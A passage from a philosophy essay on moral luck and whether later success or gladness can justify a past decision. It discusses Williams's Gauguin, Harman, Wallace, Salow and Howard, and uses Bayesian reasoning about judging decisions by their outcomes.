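2. If he turns out to lack the gift, he has nothing to say for himself.
3. If he succeeds, painting gives his life much of its meaning, and he looks back from within that life. He may be sorry for what his family suffered, but he cannot, all things considered, wish that he had stayed.
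4. So if anything justifies him, it does so only afterwards, and partly by luck.

Williams did not think most decisions are like this. After an ordinary choice, someone can feel outcome regret and still stand by their reasoning. He suggests that there is a point in standing by it because they will face similar choices again and can reason in the same way. Gauguin's choice helps determine what he will later care about, and it does not matter to him as one of a series of similar choices.

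Williams makes a similar point against John Rawls, who advised people to act so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. In Williams's view, Rawls treats a life as though someone could survey all of it from one neutral position, but the person who looks back is partly a product of the choice.

### Two ways of failing

If Gauguin injures himself on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he will never know whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this an extrinsic failure, because the cause lies outside the project. If Gauguin reaches Tahiti, paints for years and discovers that he has no real gift, the failure is intrinsic. Williams writes that what would prove him wrong is not just "that it failed, but that he failed". Gauguin staked everything on being a gifted painter, and only the intrinsic failure shows that he is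 not.

Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband for Vronsky, doing great harm to her son. She might have been able to live with that harm if her new life had gone well. But society's treatment of the couple and her own state of mind put more strain on the relationship than it can withstand, and she kills herself. Williams thinks she finds what she did unbearable because only the life she hoped for could have justified it. Gauguin's intrinsic luck lies mostly in himself, but some of Anna's lies in Vronsky, which Williams considers more typical. If Vronsky had killed himself, that would also have been a failure of the project, whereas his death in an accident would have been an extrinsic misfortune.

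| | Gauguin | Anna | Williams's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | He does valuable work | The life with Vronsky goes well | A basis for thinking the choice justified |
| Intrinsic failure | He lacks the gift | The relationship breaks down | Unjustified |
| Extrinsic failure | An injury stops him painting | Vronsky dies in an accident | Neither justified nor unjustified |

Success can also come from outside the project. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* imagines an eccentric critic who finds a way to make Gauguin's mediocre work meaningful to people. Williams doesn't discuss such a case, but presumably this Gauguin would be neither justified nor unjustified.

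The distinction makes it less clear that the outcome itself justifies anything. Gauguin presumably either had the gift or lacked it on the day he left, and his later paintings only reveal which. Williams says that Gauguin is lucky to turn out to be the man he hoped he was, when for all he knew he might not have been. That sounds much like the objective standard. Anna's case fits this description less well, because it was probably not yet settled when she left how she and Vronsky would cope.

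### Whether he could have weighed his chances

Williams asks whether a moral rule could have justified Gauguin in advance, and rejects three candidates. A rule that great artists may neglect their families is no use to someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. A rule for people who are *reasonably* convinced seems to him even worse, and he asks rhetorically whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.

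Perhaps Gauguin should estimate his chances of success before he decides. He could ask other painters to look at his work and find out what became of people who gave up everything to paint. He still wouldn't know whether he would succeed, but he would have some idea of his chances, and a firm deciding whether to release a product has no better kind of evidence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists other things that Gauguin could have considered, such as what would happen to his family, whether they would hold back his painting, and whether the South Seas would help it. If he had never painted anything and just felt that he was destined for greatness, that would count heavily against his decision. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, makes the case harder for Williams by imagining a Gauguin who had passion but no sign of ability when he left, and who still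 became just as great a painter. It would be very strange to say that this man had been justified in thinking he could succeed. Rosell also wonders why Gauguin could not have developed his art at home. If he could have, leaving may have been a poor choice even for a man with obvious talent.

A rough estimate of the chance of success would sometimes be enough. Suppose success would be worth 100 units and leaving would do 20 units of harm to Gauguin's family whether or not he succeeded. Leaving would then have a positive expected value only if the chance of success were above 20%. If all the evidence he can get suggests a chance between 1% and 5%, he can tell that the expected value is negative without a more precise figure. If a hundred such painters left and three succeeded, the successes would be worth 300 units and the harm to the families would total 2,000. On Williams's account, the three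 would be justified and those who lacked the gift would not, although they all had the same reasons for leaving.

Williams would object to using numbers here. He denies that there is any neutral scale for comparing one life and its satisfactions with a very different one, since what Gauguin will want depends on which life he chooses. He also complains that a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they produce, would apparently have to say that Gauguin's decision was better the more popular he became. These are fair criticisms of the arithmetic, but one can still ask, without numbers, how good the signs of talent were and how badly the family was likely to fare.

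Gauguin's sincerity doesn't help him much either. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and “Moral Luck”*, gives examples of people who mean well and still fall short, including relatives who fuss oppressively over an elderly invalid because they exaggerate his mental decline. A person who cares about his family should also find out how leaving will affect them.

Nothing Gauguin knew could settle whether he would succeed, but Williams needs the stronger claim that nothing Gauguin knew could settle whether he was justified in trying. Williams offers little support for this claim beyond his attack on the three rules. He even allows that we might take Gauguin less seriously if Gauguin had not thought about his situation as carefully as it permitted. In some cases, the evidence may be so thin that no estimate is better than any other. The prospective standard might then fail to settle whether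 the decision was justified, but it would not follow that the outcome settles it.

A failed Gauguin can probably also say something in his own defense if he had good evidence of talent. Susan Mendus, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article quotes, thinks that even a Gauguin who fails has reason to believe that it was worth trying. Williams reaches his bleaker conclusion partly by assuming that Gauguin finds nothing else to live for. He admits that this is a simplification, and that people may form new projects while failing. For example, a failed painter who became a good teacher might look back on the venture differently.

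### Whether he can regret it

This leaves the claim that a successful Gauguin cannot wish he had stayed. Williams might mean only that Gauguin values his painting too highly to wish that. But *Luck and Identity* (Dan-Cohen, 2008) points out that we would then learn nothing from his lack of regret. Gauguin was willing to sacrifice his family's interests for the mere possibility of success, so it is hardly surprising if he accepts the sacrifice once he succeeds.

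Dan-Cohen offers a different explanation. He suggests that who a person is depends partly on the life they have actually led, as well as on things like having the same body. Some projects are so central to a life that they define the person, and painting defines the successful Gauguin. If he had stayed in France and become a bank teller, the teller would have been a different person. So if Gauguin wished he had stayed, he would be wishing to be someone else, which Dan-Cohen considers incoherent. The failed Gauguin doesn't have this problem, because not being a painter is seldom anyone's defining project. He can wish he had never gone, unless he has wallowed in his failure for so long that it has become his way of life.

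Dan-Cohen's view is hard to accept, because a famous painter who says "I could have stayed" certainly seems to be talking about himself. Dan-Cohen answers that the sentence is true as a report of the options that were once open, but does not describe another way *his* life could have gone. He doesn't try to prove the theory of identity behind this answer, only to work out some of what follows from it.

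Even if Gauguin cannot regret his choice, that does not justify it, as Dan-Cohen argues against Williams. Dan-Cohen imagines a lifelong swindler who realises in old age how nasty and wasteful his life has been. If swindling has made him who he is, he cannot coherently wish he had lived honestly, any more than Gauguin can wish he had stayed at the bank. This does not justify the swindling. He can still judge that his life was bad, just as someone who chooses the lesser of two evils need not like what they get. Gauguin, too, may be unable to regret leaving and still recognise that he harmed other people without justification.

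The opposite choice might also pass Williams's test. If Gauguin had stayed and become a devoted father, fatherhood could have given his life its meaning, and he might then have been unable to wish he had left. If either choice can pass when it goes well, the test cannot determine which one he ought to have made.

### What kind of justification it would be

Williams concedes that even if Gauguin succeeds, he may have nothing to say to his family, who do not have to accept his justification. He compares them with people whom a politician has cheated, used or injured for a good end. The rest of us may have reason to approve of what the politician did, but the victims' complaints are still justified, and it would be patronising to tell them they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. If success justifies Gauguin, it does so mainly to himself, and perhaps to people who are grateful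 for his paintings.

Thomas Nagel, whose reply appeared alongside the original paper, concluded that Gauguin's feelings about his success need not be moral. Williams partly agrees. He denies that a moral justification must silence every complaint, but is prepared to accept that Gauguin doesn't acquire a moral justification. He still insists that Gauguin takes his risk "within morality", because a man who cares about his family will be left with nothing but regret if he fails.

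The justification could instead be rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article reconstructs the question as whether Gauguin, given his interests, had good reason to think that leaving would improve his chances of becoming a great painter. Williams can then present a dilemma. If Gauguin's choice was morally wrong but luck made it rational, and we are glad that he made it, then moral value is not supreme. If the choice's moral status instead depends on whether it was rational, then morality depends on luck too.

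But rational justification in this sense seems to depend on Gauguin's evidence. Even philosophers who think it depends on facts outside a person's mind usually ask how things were *likely* to turn out, not how they did. Rosell also notes that if leaving was the rational choice because painting gave Gauguin's life its meaning, then staying with his family would have been irrational, and it seems wrong to say that of someone who gives up an ambition to look after his children.

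Lang (2018), in *Gauguin’s lucky escape*, tries six accounts of what the justification might consist in. Some are refinements of others, and they come down to four ideas:

- **The value of the paintings.** This explains why Gauguin has to succeed. But an injury and a lack of talent would then matter equally, since neither leaves any great paintings, and Anna was never going to produce anything for the world.
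- **Self-realisation.** This covers Anna, but it makes success unnecessary. Lang imagines a "Gauguin 2", who only wants to spend his days painting and is quite content to do it badly.
- **The absence of regret.** Success might justify Gauguin by removing his regret, but people who fail to regret something may simply have stopped caring about it.
- **A change of outlook.** Success gives Gauguin a new point of view, from which he can endorse both his painting and what he did for the sake of it.

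Lang thinks a version of the last idea is the most refined reading of Williams's argument, but he isn't persuaded by it. He describes a "Gauguin 3", who achieves very little, is disappointed, and later comes to feel that the attempt was worthwhile in itself. This Gauguin's outlook has also changed, so by the same reasoning he would be justified without having succeeded at anything. People's outlooks can also change for the worse. Williams wants to say that a successful Gauguin has escaped ordinary moral criticism, but someone who accepts that criticism can reply that Gauguin has merely abandoned morality. Lang finds nothing in the argument to show that Williams's description is better.

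In a 1993 postscript, Williams asked what anyone gains by insisting that a reaction is or is not a *moral* one. If other people shun and despise someone, and he despises himself, it is no comfort to hear that these reactions are not moral. Lang observes that this makes it harder to see what Gauguin gets from his success, because his family can still say everything they said before. If he gains something valuable because their complaints have lost some of their moral force, then moral criticism must be special after all, which Williams wanted to deny.

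The postscript also appeals to people's gratitude that Gauguin left. Rosell replies with the example of the invasion of Iraq. If the country became a peaceful democracy within a few years, many Iraqis might be grateful, and supporters of the war would call it justified. But Rosell thinks that, in one very important respect, the decision was already justified or unjustified when the invaders made it. He also reports that Williams admitted to relying on a somewhat "romantic" picture of the artist. That may explain some of the example's appeal, since it is easier to forgive Gauguin for abandoning his children after seeing his paintings.

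### If the argument fails

The argument does not seem to show that success can justify a decision that was unjustified when it was made. But Williams is still right that success would leave Gauguin with an achievement as well as the harm he did, rather than the harm alone. It would be odd if this did not affect how he felt about his life, and he need not be confused if it does. Rosell, who rejects the appeal to gratitude, still thinks that outcomes matter to justification in some way, because the aim of deliberating is to succeed.

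Williams's broader criticism of morality also survives. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that people can find things important without first relating them to moral obligation. Lang points out that Williams could defend this without showing that luck ever justified anyone.

Even if the argument works, it applies to very few risky decisions. Williams says that the project must shape the chooser's sense of what matters in life; great risk and a substantial outcome are not enough. He also discusses a trustee who gambles with children's money. The trustee is not entitled to do this even if the children will get all the profits, and winning does not begin to remove the objection. Gauguin's family could raise a similar objection, and Williams does not claim that the paintings would remove it. The managers who release an untested product are risking other people's money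 and safety, so they are much more like the trustee than like Gauguin.

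## Being glad afterwards: later endorsement

People often decide by imagining how they will feel later. Someone torn between finishing a paper and watching a film thinks "if I work tonight, I'll be glad I did", and gets to work. This reasoning assumes only that foreseeable later endorsement is a sign of which option is better, so it does not require Williams's idea that success can justify a choice.

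Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when people can rely on that sign. She uses "glad" to mean preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would otherwise have happened. A person can be glad in this sense without feeling cheerful.

### Reflection for Desires

Some predictions of later gladness obviously give no support to a decision. A drug might make someone delighted with choices that were ruining her, or misleading evidence from an expedition might convince an explorer that she had made a great discovery. Harman sets such cases aside and considers only later gladness that is reasonable and well informed.

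Even then, a puzzle remains. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that being a good mother would be easier when she is older, and that having a baby now will probably hurt her education. She also knows that if she goes ahead, she will love the child dearly and will not wish she had waited. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait, but if "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason to finish the paper, it is hard to see why it isn't a good reason to have the baby.

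To find the mistake, Harman formulates a principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires, that might lie behind the reasoning. On this principle, if a person reasonably expects that she will later have some reasonable preference, and that she will then be no worse than she is now at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable, she should already have that preference.

Reflection for Desires gets its appeal from a similar principle about beliefs. Suppose someone knows that by tomorrow evening she will have seen the forecast and will reasonably be 80% confident of rain on Saturday. It seems she should be 80% confident now, because her future self will be better informed. Philosophers disagree about whether the principle about beliefs is true, but Harman argues that Reflection for Desires is false either way. Once the girl has decided to conceive, she can predict that she will reasonably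 prefer having done so, but she should not prefer it now.

Harman's other counterexample involves parents who can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Without it, he will very likely grow up to be a happy man whose friendships and interests owe a lot to his deafness. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone so different. Harman still thinks they should prefer the implant. She also describes someone who is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. This person doesn't mind being what others would call lazy and likes being someone who challenges authority, but expects to become tougher and more respectful in the Reserves and to value the change. Harman admits that "I'll be glad I did it" may sound like good reasoning here, but she thinks it goes wrong in the same way.

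Harman acknowledges that her claim about deafness is controversial. She thinks being deaf closes off important possibilities and that the distinctive experiences of deaf life do not make up for this loss. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) sees no sufficient reason to believe that the child's life would go better with the implant, and notes that many members of the Deaf community would reject Harman's comparison.

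The case against Reflection for Desires does not depend on who is right about this. The principle implies that parents who have decided against the implant *should* prefer to do without it, so the principle fails even if both preferences are permissible. Harman needs the stronger claim only for some further conclusions, such as that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they ought to care about.

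### Why the preference does not carry back

Harman rejects the reply that the mother's love has clouded her judgement. The mother may see that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, yet still prefer the world that contains this child. It would be odd to call that preference a mistake. But she did not have the same reason for it before she conceived, because there was no such child for her to love.

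A better-informed future self is a good guide to what to believe, because the standard for a belief is truth no matter when someone holds it. Reasonable preferences are different because they depend partly on a person's attachments, which can form and fade. In Arntzenius's example, one could trust the friend's advice because he had the same values and knew more. The future mother may know nothing relevant that the girl doesn't, and she has a love for her child that the girl lacks.

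Velleman explains the case differently in *Persons in Prospect*. He thinks the mother can still believe that she should not have had a child at fourteen, all things considered, while being thankful, all things considered, for the child she has. Her regret is about "the child I had at fourteen", a description she could have used beforehand, while her gratitude is about the boy himself, whom she can love only because she has met him. Two conflicting verdicts would not help someone who still had to choose, but she can hold both because her choice is already made. When she made it, she had grounds only for the verdict against having a child at fourteen.

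The unfinished paper raises no such problem. Working is the better way to spend the evening, which is why the writer should do it and also why she will be glad she did. Harman concludes that expecting to be glad is usually a good reason to *believe* that one should do something, though other facts can defeat it. The gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It might also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become, which seems to be the army recruit's problem. Even when the reasoning is good, Harman doesn't claim that future gladness makes the choice right.

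### Glad whichever way

Suppose the girl waits and has a son, Tommy, in her twenties. She will then be glad that she waited, because otherwise Tommy would not exist. So she can predict that she will be glad whatever she does, and the same reasoning implies that she both should and should not conceive now.

Harman also rejects the view that one can't go wrong in such cases. She argues that waiting would be so much better for the girl that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and that an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

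Asking which choice would leave a person *more* glad doesn't help either, because the worse choice can lead to the stronger gladness. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just making ends meet. A fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off, so she should not have one. But if she did, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence.

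A more cautious principle is that one should do something if one will reasonably be glad of having done it *and* would reasonably regret not having done it. None of Harman's cases refutes this principle, but she leaves open whether it is true. If love can make it reasonable to be glad of the worse outcome, perhaps some aversion could make it reasonable to regret the better one. Harman looks for an example in which someone rightly does something that leads to her own torture, but doesn't find a convincing one. If the person had to undergo torture to save her child, it hardly seems that she could reasonably wish she had refused. If such aversions exist, the cautious principle would be false, and so would a rule Harman attributes to Arntzenius, that one should not do anything one will regret having done.

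### Attachment without justification

R. Jay Wallace uses the teenage mother to argue against Williams. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), he defines all-in regret as preferring that something had gone differently, such that one would change it if one could. Affirmation is the opposite preference, and nobody can have both about the same thing at once. All-in regret is stronger than just having regrets, so the mother can feel pain about how young she was without wishing she could undo the decision.

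Wallace thinks that love can commit people to affirming past decisions without their noticing. A mother who wholeheartedly affirms her child's existence must also affirm her decision to conceive, because the child would not have existed without it. Similarly, someone who intends an end must also intend the necessary means. Wallace calls this the affirmation dynamic. The mother therefore cannot regret her decision all things considered, but it was still wrong when she made it. Likewise, even if Gauguin cannot regret leaving his family, Wallace thinks this does not justify his having left. Dan-Cohen reached much the same conclusion from his theory of identity, but Wallace needs only the claim that people become attached to things.

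People can also be glad of something without affirming what led to it. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, gives the example of firefighters who rescue people from a burning building. Given the fire, we are glad they did so, but we need not be glad of the fire. He concedes that the commitment is harder to explain in Gauguin's case than in the mother's. Her child would not have existed without her decision, whereas Gauguin would still have had a life of some sort without his paintings. Something more like a need for his attitudes to be coherent prevents his regret.

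Two commentators, Jimmy Lenman and Karen Jones, challenged the first step of the dynamic. Lenman pointed out that a fertilised egg can be frozen, so the mother could wish that she had carried the very same child when she was older. Wallace, in *Replies*, agrees that she can wish this, but she can also ask what would in fact have happened if she had not conceived at fourteen, and the realistic answer is that her child would never have existed. Jones asked why anyone needs a view about such questions in order to love a child well. Wallace admits to being tempted by this, but suspects that a parent with no view about whether her child should exist would be appreciating him without being fully attached to him.

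On Wallace's view, loving people may commit us to affirming a past war or famine, because we can't be sure they would exist if it had not happened. Wallace accepts this alarming consequence and calls it a modest form of nihilism. We may well doubt that love commits us to so much. But anyone who accepts that it does has an excellent reason to deny that affirming something justifies it, since nobody's love for their grandchildren could justify a famine.

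### New values and old information

Salow, in *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, agrees with Harman and Wallace that later endorsement cannot make a wrong act right, but he thinks that it can make blame inappropriate. This depends on how one looks back. One can judge an old decision by everything one knows today, or one can use today's values but only the information that was available at the time. Salow's examples show the difference:

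- **Gauguin the Gambler** takes his family's life savings to Las Vegas, puts everything on zero at roulette, and wins. He is glad he did it, though the thought of the risk makes him feel sick.
- **Gauguin the Ill-Fated** leaves his family to pursue what is only a hobby. He turns out to be extremely talented, but then an illness stops him painting. He now thinks that art is worth such sacrifices. Since he was going to fall ill, however, he wishes he had stayed.
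- **The adoptive parents** can take either Alfred or Bob. Alfred would have a reasonably satisfying life without them, while Bob would almost inevitably grow up miserable and isolated. They choose Alfred for his cute smile, which they can see is not a good enough reason. Later they love him as their son and are extremely glad that they chose him.

| | Judged by everything known today | Judged by today's values and the old information |
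|---|---|---|
| Gauguin the Gambler | Glad he did it | Rejects it |
| Gauguin the Ill-Fated | Wishes he had stayed | Approves |
| Adoptive parents | Glad they did it | Approve |

The only thing that supports the Gambler's bet afterwards is information he didn't have when he placed it. A Las Vegas roulette wheel typically has 38 pockets and returns 36 times the stake on a winning number. If the family's savings were 100, the bet had an expected value of 36/38 × 100, or about 95, and a 37 in 38 chance of leaving them with nothing. Winning hasn't changed his values in a way that would make that a good bet, and Salow thinks he remains fully open to blame. The managers who skipped the test and are glad that their product was safe are in the same position.

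In the adoption case, the information stays the same and the values change. Suppose that adoption would improve Alfred's life by 20 units and Bob's by 60. Impartially, the couple should choose Bob. But parents may care more about their own child than about other people's. If, after adopting Alfred, they give his welfare four times as much weight as Bob's, choosing Alfred scores 80 against 60. Any weight above three would also favour Alfred. Salow counts only values that have a genuine claim on a person, since otherwise people could endorse anything they had done by acquiring perverse enough priorities.

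He uses another example to argue that blame then lapses. Omar can sail to one island and save your daughter, or to another and save three other children. He has no special relationship with any of them, so he ought to save the three. He saves your daughter, because hers is the only face he can picture. Omar has acted wrongly and has no excuse, and the other parents may blame him. But it would be very strange for *you* to blame him, when you would have done the same in his place and would have been right to. Salow infers that people cannot appropriately blame an act if their own legitimate attachments would support it, given what the agent knew. He then treats a person's past self like another person. Alfred's parents now stand to their earlier selves roughly as you stand to Omar, so they should not feel remorse. And if blaming people means calling on them to feel remorse, nobody else should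 blame them either.

The example is persuasive, but the steps that follow are less so. You did not leave the three children to die, whereas Alfred's parents did pass over Bob. People still seem answerable for what they did even if they have grown to love the result. Salow notices a related problem. Being complicit in someone's wrongdoing can make it inappropriate to blame them, yet people are always complicit in their own acts and can still blame themselves. He replies only that the comparison seems to hold for attachments.

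A further difficulty is that "we love Alfred" would be a poor reply to Bob if he grew up in misery and learned why. Salow considers limiting his claim so that only third parties would be unjustified in blaming the couple, but then it is hard to explain why outsiders could not take up Bob's complaint. Salow is inclined to say that Bob may be upset, and may perhaps even demand compensation, but is not ultimately justified in blaming the couple. It would be simpler to say that they should be ashamed of having chosen between two children on the basis of a smile, and can still be glad that they have Alfred. If Velleman is right about the teenage mother, feeling both is not irrational.

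It is also unclear whether Salow's view helps Gauguin. In the earlier illustration, leaving made sense only if the chance of success was above 20%. If Gauguin's later values made success worth ten times as much, a chance above 2% would be enough, and a keen amateur might have had that chance. But Gauguin would have to be *entitled* to those values, and Salow himself doubts that even a successful artist is entitled to rank his art and self-fulfilment above his obligations to his family.

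### Endorsement by other people

In most of these cases, the person who is glad is the one who chose. But people also defend what they do to others by predicting "you'll be glad I did it", as parents do about piano lessons. Howard asks whether this prediction can show that parents may treat their child this way. That is a narrower question than what they ought to do overall, since a permissible choice may not be the best one.

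Howard quotes Gerald Dworkin's defence of parental paternalism, the practice of restricting children for their own good. Dworkin called it a wager that the children will later recognise the wisdom of the restrictions, and he spoke of "future-oriented consent". "Consent" may be the wrong word, because people normally consent in advance, and it is debatable whether they can do so afterwards. Howard prefers "endorsement", by which she means seeing the decision itself as justified rather than just welcoming the result. If a father risks his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be happy to have the money without thinking the father was right to gamble.

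The appeal to future endorsement has some advantages. It requires parents to consider what their child will come to value, and not only what they think is good for him. If they cannot imagine the life he will lead, they can ask people who have lived it. But it does not allow later thanks to justify a decision, because a wager is reasonable or unreasonable when one makes it. On this view, parents who had good reason to expect their child's approval acted permissibly even if he never gives it, and a child's approval does not justify what reckless parents did. Future-oriented consent is therefore a version of the prospective standard in which parents estimate the child's likely attitudes.

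The obvious worry is that the treatment may produce the approval. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who could use shock therapy to make a patient abandon a philosophical belief, and who could predict that the patient would later endorse both the new belief and the therapy. Howard adds a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old man from the Fratellini family of clowns, who explained on French television that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The old man regretted that people now took a poor view of that sort of thing.

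Howard thinks that Rawls was too quick to dismiss approval of this kind. Everyone's values have causes, and someone who loves music because of compulsory lessons can give reasons for loving it that do not mention the lessons. The clown's approval is suspect because the injury took away many of his other options. People sometimes unknowingly adjust their wishes to what is still possible for them, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. The clown's father could not have known whether the boy would be truly glad or merely reconciled. Loss of options is not a sharp test, however, because ten hours of violin practice a day would also narrow a child's options. It also doesn't settle the implant case, where Howard argues that a mother can reasonably deny that staying deaf would significantly reduce her son's options, though it would make some goals harder to reach.

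Howard's main proposal is to predict the person's attitude to each option and not only to the one that the decision-maker favours. She includes Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out:

| Choice | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it does not | What the attitudes support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Working on it |
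| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only reconciled | Reasonably glad | Leaving his legs alone |
| Giving the baby an implant | Reasonably glad | Reasonably glad | Neither option |
| Sending Milo to school | Wishes he had stayed at home | Wishes he had gone | Neither option |

Howard is more sceptical about predicted gladness than Harman, who treats it as good evidence unless something defeats it. Howard thinks it shows nothing by itself, even in everyday cases. Someone might be glad to have worked on a paper, but equally glad to have spent the evening with an old friend. These attitudes support neither option, so the decision-maker needs other reasons.

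Even reasonable and independent approval does not always remove a complaint. Derek Parfit suggested that the fourteen-year-old's child would probably waive any right to have had a better start, because he would be glad to be alive. Velleman replies that the child can be glad he was born and still tell his mother that she was wrong to have a child then. The child is especially likely to say so once he sees that other parents gave their children the best start they could.

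### When later endorsement is evidence

What people think of a choice after living with it still matters, but how much their approval shows depends on why they approve.

Later endorsement shows more if the person has since learned something relevant that they did not know when they chose. A patient who has lived with the side effects of a treatment for five years knows how bad they are, and doctors can use what she tells them to advise other patients. But if she approves only because she was lucky, her approval is evidence that the treatment turned out well for her, not that it was a good bet. It helps to ask whether she would choose it again with the same odds, knowing only what she knew then, a question to which Gauguin the Gambler would have to answer no.

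One should also check whether the choice itself produced the attitude. If a former army recruit is glad she enlisted because she learned to repair engines, a civilian can see the value in that. But if her reason is that she has come to admire obedience, her gladness may show little more than that the training worked. As the music lessons suggest, a choice can cause an attitude without discrediting it, so it matters whether she can give reasons that make sense to people who did not go through the same change.

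Later approval of a choice is also weak evidence for it unless we know how people feel after the alternative. Suppose that 90% of people who emigrate say they are glad they did, and 90% of those who considered it but stayed say they are glad too. These figures give no reason to prefer emigrating. If only 40% of those who stayed were glad, emigrating would look better, although the comparison would still be imperfect because people tend to choose what suits them.

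Finally, we must also consider the people who lost, including those who cannot speak for themselves. Suppose that 100 patients have a risky operation, 20 of them die, and 76 of the 80 survivors are glad that they had it. In a survey of the survivors, 95% would approve, but they make up only 76% of the people who took the risk. If all 100 could have lived for years without the operation, the survey leaves out the patients who lost the most, the 20 who died. Other losers are alive but easy to overlook. Everyone in Alfred's family is delighted with the adoption, so an outsider would have to find Bob to learn what was wrong with it.

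## One outcome as evidence about the decision

A patient's survival after an operation gives people a little reason to think well of the surgeon, and a death gives them some reason for suspicion, but neither result settles whether the decision to operate was sound. Still, outsiders often know nothing about how the surgeon reached that decision, so the result is most of their evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much one result should change their opinion of the decision.

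Suppose that the firm's test is imperfect and misses one flaw in ten. As before, one new product in ten has a serious flaw. Careful firms test, so only 1% of them end up selling a flawed product. Careless firms skip the test, so 10% of them do. A judge knows these rates but can't tell which kind of firm she is dealing with, and she starts out thinking that the two are equally likely. Among 2,000 firms, half of each kind, the average results would be:

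| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Share that were careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product works | 990 | 900 | 47.6% |
| Product is flawed | 10 | 100 | 90.9% |

A success should therefore lower her probability that the firm was careless from 50% to only 47.6%, whereas a failure should raise it to 90.9%.

The calculation is easier in odds. The judge multiplies her starting odds that the firm was careless by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the firm was careless divided by its probability if the firm was careful. For a failure the ratio is 0.10/0.01 = 10, so even odds become 10 to 1. For a success it is 0.90/0.99, or 10/11, so even odds become 10 to 11.

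Although the ratio stays the same, her conclusion depends on her starting odds. Suppose inspections in this industry are so strict that only 5% of firms are careless. The odds that the firm was careless then start at 1 to 19, and a failure raises them to 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. She should be much more suspicious than before but still think the firm was probably careful. If 90% of firms are careless, a success lowers the probability that this one was careless only to 89%.

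### Why a failure usually shows more

A success is such weak evidence because careless firms nearly always succeed too. Even if careful firms never failed, the likelihood ratio for a success would be 0.90/1, and the probability of carelessness would fall only to 47.4%. The ratio for a failure can grow without limit as careful firms fail less often. If they failed once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred, the ratio would be 100, and the judge would be 99% sure that the firm was careless.

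The two possible changes to the judge's estimate also have to cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, she could predict which way her estimate would move on average and should have adjusted it already. Before she hears the result, she expects a success with probability 94.5% and a failure with probability 5.5%. A success would lower her estimate by 2.4 points and a failure would raise it by 40.9. Because a success is much more likely, it can change her estimate only slightly.

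The asymmetry therefore depends on how rare the result is, not on whether it is good or bad. Suppose able research teams solve a certain kind of problem 10% of the time and weak teams 1% of the time. A solution then raises the probability that a team is able from 50% to 90.9%, and a failure lowers it to 47.6%. Gauguin's great paintings are likewise strong evidence of a gift, because few people without one produce any.

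The judge also has to use failure rates for comparable decisions. If careful surgeons accept very ill patients whom careless ones turn away, the careful surgeons might lose 15% of their patients and the careless ones 10%. A death would then *lower* the probability that the surgeon was careless from 50% to 40%. A judge who knew how ill the patient was could avoid this error by comparing the surgeons' death rates for similarly ill patients.

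A bad result is legitimate evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions lead to such results more often than good ones do. This inference matters in court. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin argues that bad outcomes can indicate bad decision-making.

### Three classes of information

The judge uses the result to guess at something she cannot see. Baron and Hershey make this precise by dividing the relevant information into three classes:

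- **Actor Information**, which only the decision-maker had when deciding, such as an internal report on the product.
- **Judge Information**, which only the judge has when evaluating the decision. This normally includes the outcome.
- **Joint Information**, which both of them have, such as published failure rates.

Suppose the firm now opens its records, which show that the managers skipped the test even though their evidence supported a 10% risk. This Actor Information is now Joint Information. The result was useful only as evidence of what the records contained, so it no longer matters whether this firm is one of the 900 careless firms in the table that succeeded or one of the 100 that failed. The same holds for a firm whose records show that it tested.

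Baron and Hershey add that an outcome is a clue to the decision-maker's probabilities but not to what the decision-maker wanted. If a patient dies in surgery, we might infer that the operation looked dangerous beforehand. But we learn nothing about how much the patient minded the pain that surgery would have relieved, which also matters to whether it was a sound choice.

Baron and Hershey think that judging by outcomes is most useful when the decision-maker knew much more than the judge does, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge. Suppose managers say they tested a product, and the judge is 90% confident that they did. Suppose also that the chance of a flaw is 10% without the test and 1% with it. If the product proves to be flawed, the probability that they skipped the test rises from 10% to 53%, or 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.009). But a judge who has no reason to doubt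 what she has heard would be wrong to start doubting it just because things went badly, and Baron and Hershey suspect that people do this.

An outcome also stops being Judge Information when the same person has to decide again. In one of their examples, a student wins by drawing a red card from either an ordinary deck, half of it red, or a "mystery" deck with an unknown proportion of red cards. The student draws from the mystery deck first. After the card is put back, the student switches to the ordinary deck for a second draw. If every proportion of red seemed equally likely at the start, a red card raises the chance of another red from the mystery deck to about two thirds, and a black card lowers it to about one third. Switching is therefore sensible after a loss and a mistake after a win, whatever the second card turns out to be.

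### Hedden's defence of hindsight

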